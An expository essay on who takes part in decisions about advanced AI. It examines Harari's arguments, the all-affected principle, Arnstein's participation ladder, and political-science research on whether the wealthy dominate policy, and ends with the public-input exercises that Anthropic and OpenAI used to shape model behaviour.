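# Who takes part in decisions about advanced AI, and whether the wealthy get their way

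## Harari's claim and how it can be tested

Researchers in political theory, urban planning and computer science study public participation in decisions about artificial intelligence (AI). A few companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Those companies, and the governments that regulate or finance them, decide what the systems may do and how quickly new ones appear, and their decisions affect people in nearly every country. Some companies and governments have invited the public to contribute through surveys, consultations and assemblies. Critics say that these exercises change little and that rich or powerful minorities still decide the outcome.

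Checking such claims requires fixed definitions of participation and influence. Participation is taking part in a process that leads to a decision, whether or not doing so affects the decision. Influence is the difference a person or group makes to the outcome, compared with what would have happened without them.

### The argument of *21 Lessons*

Yuval Noah Harari, a historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, writes on the first page of his widely read *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018) that anybody may in theory join the debate about humanity's future, but people often don't notice that it is going on. Billions have no time to look into it because they have jobs, children and elderly parents. But if others decide the future while you are busy feeding and clothing your children, he warns, "you and they will not be exempt from the consequences". He calls this very unfair.

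Taken apart, the argument has three premises:

- Somebody is deciding the future of humanity now, or soon will.
- Most people lack the time and the information to take part.
- Absence exempts nobody from the consequences.

Harari defends the opening premise a few pages later. He argues that AI and biotechnology are giving people the power to re-engineer life, and that somebody will have to choose how to use it. Engineers are less patient than philosophers, he says, and investors are the least patient. If nobody chooses, the market will impose a "blind reply". Some of what he calls deciding may therefore be an outcome that no one chose, which makes it harder to work out who influenced it.

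One objection to the premise about time is that busy people elect others to act for them. Harari answers in the opening chapter that engineers directed the internet revolution more than political parties did, and asks, "Did you ever vote about the Internet?" That is a fair point about the internet in the 1990s, but for AI it has to be checked case by case, because some legislatures have passed laws on it. The premise about consequences needs little defence, since a truck driver who missed the debate on automation can still lose his job to it.

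In Harari's account, people stay away because they lack time and information, not because anyone shuts them out. He therefore offers clarity, and will have done his job if even a handful more people join in. He concedes that he has no lessons for a single mother in a Mumbai slum who is worried about her next meal, so the remedy is really for people who have some leisure but poor information. In a spoken version, *In a world deluged by irrelevant information, clarity is power*, he adds that censorship works by flooding people with disinformation and distractions. This is closer to exclusion, since somebody must be doing the flooding, but he does not say who, and he offers the same remedy.

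Debates about AI tend to run three claims together:

- Absence: many people take no part in the decisions.
- Nominal participation: those who do take part have no influence.
- Domination by the wealthy: outcomes follow the preferences of the rich where those conflict with the preferences of most people.

None of the three claims implies another. People can be absent and still get what they want, if their representatives do the job well. Officials can ignore a consultation that a million people answered, for reasons unrelated to anyone's wealth. The rich could get their way even in a country where everyone votes. The passage from *21 Lessons* supports only the claim about absence.

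### Data colonies and AI immigrants

Elsewhere Harari comes closer to the claim about domination. He subtitled the book's chapter on equality "Those who own the data own the future", and he warns in the introduction that algorithms might concentrate all power in "a tiny elite" while most people suffer from irrelevance, which he thinks is worse than exploitation. He went further in a speech at the World Economic Forum's 2020 meeting in Davos, which the Forum published as *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (2020). He described a future "useless class", useless from the viewpoint of the economy and the political system, and an ever more powerful elite above it. He foresaw immense wealth in a few high-tech hubs while other countries go bankrupt or become "data-colonies". He also warned that somebody in San Francisco or Beijing who held the medical and personal history of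 every politician, judge and journalist in a country could control it without soldiers.

Harari expects these forecasts to come true unless governments act to spread the benefits and power of AI. The forecasts concern who ends up rich and powerful, which doesn't establish whose preferences a given decision followed, since a company can grow rich from a policy that most voters wanted. Harari also does not simply set the wealthy against everyone else, because in the same speech he told his audience that total surveillance would threaten people like them most, as Stalin's state watched the communist elite more closely than anyone.

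Harari returned to Davos in January 2026 with a talk recorded as *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He told the leaders there that AI is an agent rather than a tool, like a knife that decides for itself whether to cut salad or kill somebody. He expects AI to take over whatever consists of words, including law and the religions of the book, because it handles words better than many people do. He compared AI systems to immigrants who travel without visas, take jobs, change the culture and owe their loyalty to "some corporation or government across the ocean", most probably in China or the United States. He asked each leader whether their country would recognise these immigrants as legal persons. On social media, he said, bots had functioned as persons for at least a decade, and anyone who minded should have acted ten years ago. He warned that in another ten years it would be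 too late to decide whether AI should function as a person in financial markets, courts and churches, because "somebody else will already have decided it for you".

Harari's argument in Davos has the same structure as the 2018 passage, but different people are missing from the decision. In the book they were parents with no time to spare, while in Davos they were heads of government and of companies, who have staff and time but may still leave the decision to others. His advice changed accordingly. The book aimed to give readers clarity, whereas in Davos he urged people already in office to decide promptly. A leader could follow that advice without ever considering how the parents would get a say.

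Emily Bender, an American linguist, objects that Harari's framing hides the people and companies who act. Much of his wording supports her objection. In the talk, AI takes over the legal system and will produce most of the words in people's minds, although a court that uses such a system has an official who bought it and a company that sold it. Similarly, the company Anthropic wrote a long document, which it calls a constitution, on what its AI model Claude should value and how it should act. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) treats this document as a precise illustration of a "political community deficit", the absence of any democratic body with authority over the principles that govern AI behaviour. Asking only what Claude will decide for itself overlooks the people at Anthropic who drafted the principles.

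Harari does mention owners, however. He says the AI immigrants serve a corporation or a government, names the two likely countries, and accuses the United States of urging other states to close their borders to human immigrants and open them to American AI. In 2020 he listed governments, corporations and armies among those likely to misuse the technology. So the objection applies to much of his language but less to what he seems to believe. It still holds where he refers to "some corporation" without naming it or identifying a particular decision, because listeners then have nobody to hold to account.

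The two views are compatible. Harari told the Davos audience the story of the British king Vortigern, who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight his wars and lost the country to them. The mercenaries made their own decisions, but it was Vortigern who decided to hire them. A test of who decides has to name a person or an organisation at each step, whether or not AI systems are agents.

### Who ought to have a say

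Harari's word "unfair" rests on what political theorists call the all-affected principle, that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in Justinian's code of Roman law that what touches all must have the approval of all. The political scientist Robert Dahl did the most to shape its modern form. He applied it to governments and thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion that anyone would find. *Democratising AI* (2023) applies the idea to AI, describing the aim of democratising AI governance as making decisions about use, development and profits reflect the will of the people they affect.

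Fung and Gray illustrate the principle's appeal with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a Texas billionaire fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms, but people in the countries that are harmed have no vote in Texas. Similarly, a company that releases an AI model worldwide can affect people abroad who have no vote in its home country.

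The first difficulty is deciding who counts as affected. Dahl repeated a Latin American friend's half-serious remark that his people should vote in United States elections because the results had such consequences for them. Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, accepts this kind of conclusion. He argues that since nobody knows in advance which option will win, everyone a decision might affect should have a vote on it through representatives, which for many decisions means everyone alive. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of separating those who decide from those who do not. In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, Mark Warren defends a narrower version. He counts only essential interests in self-development and self-determination, and he treats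 the principle as a claim about who deserves inclusion, without deriving a design for institutions from it.

A further difficulty is that decisions affect some people more than others. Angell and Huseby (2020) argue in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* that votes should be proportional to stakes. In their example, three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who is in favour, and very little to the other two, who are against. With one vote each, all three proposals fail by two to one. If, for illustration, the person with the most at stake on each proposal has three votes and the others have one each, every proposal passes by three to two, and each person gets their way on the matter that affects them most.

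The worry is that a billionaire with investments everywhere would get votes everywhere. Goodin and Ana Tanasoca avoid this by giving every person the same fixed amount of voting power to divide among the decisions that concern them. Angell and Huseby reply that money does not measure the strength of an interest. A small group of poor people who stand to lose a site on which their way of life depends may have more at stake than the investor, and autonomy matters more to those who have little of it. They concede that some rich individuals would have more influence than some poor ones. Their reply also depends on somebody weighing the interests fairly. The shareholders of an AI company would outvote the translators its product replaces if interests were measured in money, but the translators may well win if the measure is livelihoods.

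For frontier AI, the principle is therefore a poor way to decide who gets a vote, because nearly everyone could be affected. Fung and Gray describe a more modest use, which is to flag a decision for investigation when it damages the important interests of people who have no influence over it. They also report that several theorists want the principle to cover resources such as time, money and information, because these determine which choices people have. On that reading, Harari's busy parents have grounds for complaint even though nobody barred them from the debate.

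### How much power participants get

A "say" can mean anything from a feedback form to a veto. Most writers on the subject use the scale from *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), an article about federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods in American cities. Arnstein defined participation as a redistribution of power and ranked eight kinds of it, in three groups.

| Group | Rungs | What citizens get |
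|---|---|---|
| Nonparticipation | 1 Manipulation, 2 Therapy | Officials set out to "educate" or "cure" them |
| Tokenism | 3 Informing, 4 Consultation, 5 Placation | They hear, speak and finally advise, while others keep the right to decide |
| Citizen power | 6 Partnership, 7 Delegated power, 8 Citizen control | They negotiate as partners, then hold most of the seats or run the programme |

The reCAPTCHA test is an AI example of the bottom group. People classify photographs to prove that they are human, which helps to improve machine learning, but they cannot affect what anyone builds with their work. The fit is imperfect, because Arnstein's officials pretended to involve people and reCAPTCHA involves no such pretence. The fit becomes close when a company describes this kind of unpaid work as community participation.

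Tokenism is easier to find. *Position* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025), which argues for a "right to AI", puts users of ordinary AI products on the informing or consultation rung at best, because they get a survey or a feedback form while the developer keeps the authority. Anthropic's published constitution, taken by itself, counts as informing. The algorithm registers of Helsinki and Amsterdam reach consultation, because they describe the systems each city uses and let people comment.

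Citizen power also exists, mostly at a small scale. In some Indigenous language projects, the community decides who may license the data and on what terms, so developers have to negotiate with it. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a project in Montréal that lies near the border between consultation and partnership. Over two years, thirty community organisations helped build a dataset for judging images of public space, using six criteria drawn from 634 of their own concepts. The researchers then adjusted an image generator to the residents' preferences and asked residents to compare it with the original. The comparison showed a measurable but modest influence. Of 2,100 judgements, 700 favoured the adjusted model, 300 the original and 1,100 neither.

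*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) analyses the same author's atlas of 131 participatory AI projects. People took part most often in framing the problem, evaluating the system or overseeing it, and less often in developing and training models. The search favoured English and German sources. It also excluded projects that only ran user tests and gave no one influence over decisions, so the atlas tends to show the stronger examples of participatory AI.

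Arnstein acknowledged that her scheme was a simplification, since real life might have 150 rungs and neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc. A more important limit for testing claims about influence is that a rung measures only formal power, which can differ from influence. In Denver, for example, poor residents who were only consulted still changed a plan. Planners intended to teach them to be better consumers because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, so the planners dropped the classes and agreed to create credit institutions instead.

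Arnstein described survey after survey in which poor mothers said they wanted small playgrounds above all. Most of them had answered without knowing their options, and she thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free health insurance was a possibility. Their answers were sincere, but whoever left insurance off the list had already shaped them. Political scientists call this power agenda-setting. It means choosing which questions and options are open to decision, and participants seldom see it being used.

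Participation washing is the use of public involvement to make a decision look legitimate without giving the public power over it. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, brought the warning about this to AI research from fields such as international development, where agencies had used participation to overcome local resistance to their schemes. They distinguish participation as work (labelling data, often unpaid and unknowingly), participation as consultation (short projects that leave the designers with no further obligations) and participation as justice (a long partnership with shared benefits). *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) notes that this gradation closely matches Arnstein's.

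Sloane and colleagues give an economic reason why consultation doesn't keep up as a product spreads. A machine-learning product earns money by spreading to new settings at little extra cost, but consultation costs money again in each setting, so the product soon reaches people whom nobody consulted. They even doubt that a company could ever practise participation as justice. If they are right, every corporate exercise fails that standard from the start, and the standard can't distinguish better exercises from worse ones. It is therefore more useful to ask what happened to the input in a particular decision. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) finds that governance frameworks for AI rarely contain a concrete mechanism that ties what a community asks for to a change in the system. Without one, participation can be nominal even when the organisers mean well.

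### Five questions

These ideas reduce to five questions that anyone can put to a decision about AI:

1. Who chose the question? (Agenda-setting, as with the playgrounds.)
2. Who took part, and who was absent?
3. What force did their input have? (The rung on the ladder, and whether anything changed.)
4. Where preferences conflicted, whose did the outcome follow?
5. Who bears the consequences?

In an invented example, a city wants software to rank applications for public housing. The housing department and the supplier limit the options to a fast system that gives no reasons and a slower one that explains each refusal. They leave out keeping human caseworkers. Four hundred tenants answer a survey, and 340 of them prefer the slower system. An association of large landlords, who let flats to the city and want them filled quickly, writes in favour of the fast one. The council has promised only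 to read the replies, which makes this a consultation, and it buys the fast system. The outcome matches the landlords' preference and goes against that of most tenants who answered. Applicants whom the software wrongly refuses bear the consequences, and many of them never heard of the survey.

That would fit all three claims, but it would not prove that the landlords had influence. The council might have bought the fast system without their letter, because it was cheaper. To find out, a researcher would need to know what the council intended beforehand, or compare many similar decisions, as political scientists have done for wealth and policy.

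## What political science has found about wealth and policy

The best-known comparison of this kind is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They used 1,779 questions from US national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each about whether people favoured or opposed a specific change in government policy. Gilens and Page recorded whether each change happened within four years of the survey. About a third (588) did.

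They also needed to know what different groups wanted. They used people at the 50th income percentile, the middle of the distribution, to represent average citizens. They used people at the 90th percentile, who earn more than nine in ten Americans, to represent the economic elite. For organised interests, they recorded which lobbies, from business associations to trade unions and the National Rifle Association, supported or opposed each change.

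They then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how closely an outcome moves with each of several factors and gives each factor a coefficient. Here, a coefficient near zero means a group's support made little or no difference to the chance of a policy change, and a higher one means the chance rose more steeply with support.

| Group | Coefficient when considered alone | Coefficient with all three together |
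|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| The affluent | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Support from average citizens seems to matter a good deal when it is considered alone. The right-hand column in effect compares proposals that differ in their support from average citizens but not in their support from the affluent or from interest groups. Among those, extra support from average citizens made almost no difference to whether a proposal was adopted. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence" and mostly get the policies they want when the affluent want them too. Several news outlets took the findings to show that the United States is an oligarchy, a conclusion that Gilens and Page did not draw.

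Gilens and Page also found that business groups had more influence than mass-membership groups such as unions. However, their dataset contains more business groups. After they adjusted for the number of groups of each kind, the two had roughly equal influence.

### Bashir's critique and Gilens's reply

In a 2015 critique, Omar Bashir, a political scientist then at Princeton, was mainly concerned that average and affluent Americans want nearly the same things. The correlation between the two groups' support was 0.94, where 1 means that their support moves in perfect step. It was still 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey errors that affected both groups' answers. When two factors are this closely correlated, a regression may attribute the effect of both to one of them.

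Bashir tested this on artificial data built to resemble the real data. He set the coefficient for average citizens' influence at about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. In over 20% of trials, the method still estimated average citizens' influence as about zero.

Gilens replied in 2016 that the fault lay in the simulation. He argued that a high correlation makes estimates less precise but doesn't bias them, and that the margins of error were small enough to distinguish 0.03 from 0.76. He also found two problems in the artificial data. Bashir had set the coefficient before converting the outcome to a yes or no, which shrank the coefficient from 0.41 to 0.30. Bashir had then kept only the datasets, about 5% of some 50,000, that gave results close to the real ones when each group was considered alone. In these, the average estimate for ordinary citizens was only 0.11. When Gilens removed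 both steps, a coefficient of 0.41 was mistaken for zero in fewer than 1% of trials.

The reply is convincing about the simulation, so the 20% figure is not good evidence against the original result. It does not address Bashir's simpler counts, though, which involve no artificial data:

- When at least 80% of average citizens favoured a change, it happened 47% of the time. For the affluent the figure was 52%.
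- The two groups were on opposite sides in 185 cases, and average citizens got their way in 47% of them.
- The regression explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

The first count suggests that the American system resists change regardless of who wants it. Bashir accepts that the last one does not make the coefficients wrong, but it means that the model left out most of what determined whether a proposal was adopted. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that any of these groups dominates policy. The dataset also counts some decisions more than once. For example, at least nine questions concern the North American Free Trade Agreement, and each is counted as a separate victory for the affluent.

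### Getting what you want without influence

A win rate of 47% is consistent with a coefficient of 0.03 because they measure different things. The win rate measures congruence, which is agreement between what a group wants and what happens. The coefficient is an attempt to measure influence.

If average citizens and the affluent agree on 80 of 100 proposals and the government always obeys the affluent, the affluent get their way 100 times. Average citizens get theirs 80 times, although nobody in government has listened to them. Political scientists call this "democracy by coincidence". Someone who looked only at the 80% would think that democracy was working well.

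Suppose that the government ignores both groups on the 20 disputed proposals and passes a quarter of them for its own reasons. Average citizens oppose 12 of the 20 and favour 8. If three of the 12 pass, average citizens get their way on the nine that fail. If two of the 8 pass, they get their way on those two as well. Average citizens then win 11 of the 20 disputes and the affluent win nine, although neither group influenced any of the outcomes.

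The real data resemble this second case in that most proposals failed and, when the groups disagreed, average citizens were more likely than the affluent to oppose change. Average citizens may therefore have gotten their way in some of these disagreements only because most proposals fail.

Gilens accepts the distinction. In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (2015), a reply to another critic, he points out that he and Page made a claim about influence and never said that the average citizen always loses. Domination by the wealthy, as defined earlier, concerns outcomes where preferences conflict, so the count of who won such disputes is the more direct test. A split of 53 to 47 is weak evidence that the top tenth of earners dominate.

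Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reached a similar result in the conference version of *When Do the Rich Win?*. When the rich and the middle disagreed, the rich won more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. They found very little evidence that the rich were winning conservative economic policies, such as tax cuts, over the objections of everyone else. Most of the inequality they did find came from the middle and the rich together blocking policies that the poor wanted.

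### The same question in Europe

If campaign donations and weak unions explain the American result, the result should be different in Europe. Persson and Sundell (2023), in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, tested this on about 3,000 policy proposals in thirty European countries between 1978 and 2017, comparing the poorest fifth of people, the middle three-fifths and the richest fifth.

They measured congruence by the share of a group that agreed with the outcome. For a change favoured by 70% of the rich and 60% of the poor, the scores are 70 and 60 if the government adopts it and 30 and 40 if it does not. The average score over all proposals was 53.7% for the poor, 55.1% for the middle and 57.1% for the rich.

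The gap is small but consistent, and the rich had the higher average score in 92% of years and in almost every country. Persson and Sundell argue that such small advantages can add up over decades. When they instead counted how often the majority of each group got its way, the middle did best, at 51%, against 48% for the rich and 40% for the poor. They consider this count less reliable because it depends heavily on how surveys word their questions. The poor score low on both measures, but the rich lead the middle only on the first.

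Persson and Sundell also tested four common explanations: economic inequality, lax campaign-finance rules, weak unions and low turnout. None of them predicted a wider gap between rich and poor. But on campaign finance, they could only compare how far countries required parties or candidates to disclose donations, and the United States was not in the sample. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of unlimited spending in American elections.

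Researchers have also repeated Gilens's method in single countries. *Unequal Responsiveness and Government Partisanship in Northwest Europe* (Mathisen, Schakel and colleagues, 2023) pooled nearly 2,000 survey questions from Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. Among proposals on which support from middle-income and affluent people differed by at least ten percentage points, ten more points of support from the affluent was associated with a rise of about five points in the chance of adoption within two years. Extra support from middle-income people made no measurable difference. By this method, the bias towards the affluent was at least as strong as in the United States, although these countries tax and redistribute far more.

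The party in power made some difference. In Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, the bias was smaller when left-wing parties governed, but in Norway it was larger. In the pooled data, left-wing governments before 1998 responded to poor and middle-income citizens as much as to the affluent on economic and welfare policy. After 1998, Mathisen and colleagues no longer found a difference between left and right on these issues.

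It is still unclear why the bias appears in such different countries. German and Swedish campaigns are cheap and mostly publicly funded, and unions there negotiate directly with governments. Mathisen and colleagues think politicians' backgrounds are the explanation that best fits all four countries, since legislators in each come mostly from the university-educated and better-off part of the population.

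Another possible explanation is that politicians influence the affluent. Affluent people tend to follow politics more closely, so they may take their opinions from politicians or support only proposals that stand a chance. A regression would then show a strong link between their views and policy even if no politician had listened to them. Mathisen and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because the affluent would have to adjust their views to some governments and not others, but their data can't rule it out.

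In a chapter in the same volume, Mads Andreas Elkjær and Torben Iversen study who gains from taxes and public spending instead of using opinion surveys. In most of the eighteen rich democracies they studied, middle-class incomes after tax have kept pace with the economy since the 1970s, though the United States is a partial exception. They take this pattern as a sign that the middle class still has power over budgets. The finding is useful evidence on who benefits, but it has the same weakness as counting wins, because a class can gain from policies it did nothing to bring about.

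### A dispute about method

WealthPol's *What Do We Know About the Link Between Affluence and Political Responsiveness?* reviews this research and finds that the choice of statistical model is the best predictor of a study's result. Most findings that the rich dominate completely come from models that include several income groups at once, as Gilens and Page's did.

The political scientist Peter Enns (2026) argues in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* that studying only the proposals on which groups differ can also mislead. Gilens used this approach in his earlier work, and the Dutch and Norwegian researchers copied it. As an invented example of the problem, suppose that 20 more points of support among the poor always raise a proposal's chance of passing by 10 points.

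| Support among the poor | Chance of passing if the affluent are keener | Chance of passing if the poor are keener |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | (no such proposals) |
| 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 70% | (no such proposals) | 40% |

Within each column, proposals with more support among the poor are more likely to pass. But when the columns are combined, with equal numbers of both kinds of proposal in the middle row, the chance is 40% in every row, and the poor seem to have no effect. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Enns finds it in Gilens's data and concludes that the data don't support the claim that policy ignores the majority.

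The 2014 regression used all 1,779 proposals, so the paradox does not apply to it directly. Enns argues in an online supplement that the regression's correction for survey error doesn't settle the matter either. He thinks these data cannot show whether governments respond more to one income group than to another, but he does not claim to have shown that they respond equally to everyone.

The statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns how much this changes, in a published exchange titled *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires...”* (2026). Part of the old finding still holds. At a given level of support among the poor, a proposal passes more often if the affluent like it better than the poor do, as the middle row of the example shows. Enns reports this pattern in the real data too.

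Enns doubts that it amounts to an advantage. He thinks it absurd that politicians would track the difference between two groups' opinions, which they rarely know. He also asks what the affluent gain when a policy most of them oppose passes more easily because the poor oppose it even more. Gelman's reading seems more natural, since greater influence for the affluent would produce this pattern. On either reading, the claim that average citizens have no influence now looks much weaker than the claim that they have less than the affluent.

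### What the surveys leave out

None of these studies covers the very rich. Enns notes that a family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about as much as two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Some political networks of the superrich expect annual donations larger than that family's income. Page and Gilens wrote in 2017 that they suspected much of the influence they had found belonged to multimillionaires and billionaires. They may be right, and Enns agreed in the exchange with Gelman that influence differs between the 90th percentile and the top, but data on families at the 90th percentile cannot test their suspicion. The European study has the same limit, because its "rich" are a fifth of the population.

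The studies also cover only proposals that appeared in surveys. This matters because, as Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), people exercise power by keeping disputes from opening as well as by winning open ones. Their example is a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing, perhaps because he fears seeming disloyal or expects to stand alone. A researcher who counted votes at that meeting would not see that anyone had opposed the policy and lost.

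The lists of proposals in these datasets suggest that the effect is real. Mathisen and colleagues noticed that proposals to reduce redistribution were more common and more radical in the American data than in the European data. Two governments could respond equally well to their citizens and still produce very different policies if one chose among tax cuts and the other among benefit increases. Researchers cannot tell who kept other proposals off the list by running a regression on the ones that reached a survey.

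All of this research is about government decisions. When an AI company decides how its model should behave, there is usually no bill or vote to compare with public opinion, so researchers have to rely on the company's own account of whom it asked and what it changed.

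## Companies that asked the public how AI models should behave

Anthropic and OpenAI each asked about 1,000 people how its AI models should behave and compared their answers with rules its own staff had written. Both companies published accounts of this work, including some of what they did next.

### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic trains Claude with a method called Constitutional AI. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. During training, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and answers like the chosen one become more likely. Whoever writes the principles therefore has some control over how the model behaves. Anthropic's staff wrote the early list, borrowing from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

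In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that works on public input into technology, to try letting members of the public write the list of principles for an AI model. CIP had been looking for ways to involve the public in AI development, and it liked Constitutional AI because written principles steer a model directly. Anthropic announced the results in a blog post, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), and gave the aim as exploring how democratic processes can influence AI development. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account in a research paper with the same title.

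A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends. Such people had caused problems with the data in a pilot, even after the researchers tried to explain the topic. A March 2023 poll had found that 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large minority. Harari worries about these people, who have not noticed the debate.

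Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote on one another's statements. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) records the invitation: "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Each person saw a series of short statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and chose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". After 30 votes they could add statements of their own. They could not reply to each other. Participants cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and insults.

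The researchers also removed statements that a constitution could not put into effect. One of these was "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model had no means of reporting anything. This left participants able to decide how a chatbot should answer and little else. The researchers had also started the vote with 21 statements of their own, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues think these hardly affected the result, since participants added so many others. But in pilots without such examples, people had often proposed things outside the intended scope, so the examples did influence which topics participants raised.

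### Scoring agreement across groups

Polis sorts participants by how they vote. It places people with similar votes close together on a two-dimensional map and then divides the map into clusters. Here it found two, Group A with 708 people and Group B with 386. (These add up to 1,094, more than the 1,002 participants in the text, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

The researchers then gave each statement a score for group-aware consensus, or GAC:

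$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Here $s$ is a statement, $G$ is the set of opinion groups, and $P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$ is the estimated probability that a random member of group $g$ agrees with the statement. With two groups, the score is the two groups' levels of agreement multiplied together. It ranges from 0, when nobody in at least one group agrees, to 1, when everybody in both groups agrees.

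Suppose that two statements have nearly the same support overall:

| Statement | Agreement in Group A | Agreement in Group B | Agreement overall | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 82% | 87% | 0.74 |
| Second | 99% | 65% | 87% | 0.64 |

These two statements would tie in an ordinary vote. The first has a higher GAC because the smaller group agrees with it much more. The cut-off for the public constitution turned out to be 0.723, so the first would have been included and the second would not. At that cut-off, a statement needs the agreement of at least 72.3% of each group, however large either group is.

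This protects a minority from being outvoted, as intended, but it also removes rules that the groups disagree on. If 95% of Group A wanted a rule and 60% of Group B opposed it, the rule would disappear from the list, and the model would receive no instruction on the point either way. The method therefore removes most of the evidence about whose preferences win when they conflict.

The groups are also based on opinion, which need not correspond to income. The survey company balanced the sample by income, but the researchers did not break down the votes by any demographic category, citing privacy and the risk of seeming to speak for particular groups. The paper therefore cannot show whether richer participants got their way more often, the question Gilens and Page asked about American policy.

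Most statements were not very divisive. The median GAC was 0.70. A separate index runs from 0, when everyone agrees or everyone disagrees, to 1, when the two sides are equal. Its median was 0.25, the value for a statement with 80% agreement and 5% disagreement. Huang and colleagues see this as a hopeful sign that public participation could cross party lines. They also acknowledge that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. Nearly everybody can vote for an "unbiased" chatbot, even if they disagree about what counts as biased.

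### From statements to a model

Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas. To keep the two lists comparable, the researchers selected public statements from highest GAC to lowest until the public list also had 95 ideas. They merged statements that repeated an idea and reworded the rest as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Two or three people did each step by hand and settled their differences by discussion.

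The public list and Anthropic's overlapped by about half. The public list put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. Most of it seems to have come from the participants themselves, although one principle closely follows Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models' scores on two tests differed too little to matter. On a broad test of knowledge and language understanding, the model with the public's constitution scored 72.3% and the baseline, which had Anthropic's constitution, scored 72.4%. On school mathematics, they scored 85.6% and 85.2%.

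The bias test gives a model questions it lacks the information to answer. In an invented example, a young man and an old man are waiting for a bus, and the model has to choose which is bad with computers. A model that picks the old man is relying on a stereotype. The public's model showed less bias than the baseline on all nine social dimensions in the test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability, which the public's list specifically addressed.

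Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness between the two models. On harm, the models differed by 22 points on the Elo rating scale, so one would win about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just significant. They call the measure harmlessness in the text but harmfulness in the table, so it is hard to tell which model did better.

On opinion-poll questions, the public's model resembled Americans slightly less, by two to three percentage points, across the whole political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give opinions more often. If so, the result fits what participants had asked for, since they wanted an impartial chatbot rather than one that shared their views.

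The researchers acknowledge that none of these tests directly measures whether the model followed its constitution, but they give examples suggesting that it did. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why scientists accept that it was real, while the baseline refused to answer.

### What reached Claude

The public constitution remained an experiment, and Anthropic continued to train Claude on its own list. But when the company released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, to encourage respect for disability rights. The public had asked for responses that were "adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities", while Anthropic's list had no specific focus on accessibility.

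This is fairly good evidence that the public had influence. Anthropic said where the principle came from, its earlier list lacked it, and the company probably would not have added it at that point without the exercise. But the influence was very small, since roughly half of the public's ideas were new to Anthropic and the company mentioned adopting one.

In the experiment, a formula fixed by the researchers turned votes into principles, and nobody at Anthropic could strike out a popular rule because they disliked it. This gave participants a good deal of power for survey respondents, but only over a research model. For the product, Anthropic had merely consulted them, in Arnstein's sense.

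### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI began in May 2023, when its non-profit parent offered outsiders ten grants of $100,000 each to test democratic ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow. The company later brought the work in-house under the name "collective alignment".

By then OpenAI could also ask people about its Model Spec, a document first published in 2024 that sets out how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which informed some of the changes made in February 2025. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort that followed in August.

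OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. They did not read the Model Spec. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot that OpenAI chose because people might reasonably disagree about the best response. Each request came with four possible answers. A model had written three of them to represent different opinions on how to respond, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then in use, had written the fourth. Participants ranked the four, explained their ranking and rated criteria for a good answer.

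OpenAI compared these rankings with the Spec by having another of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, read the Spec and rank the same answers. On average, people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

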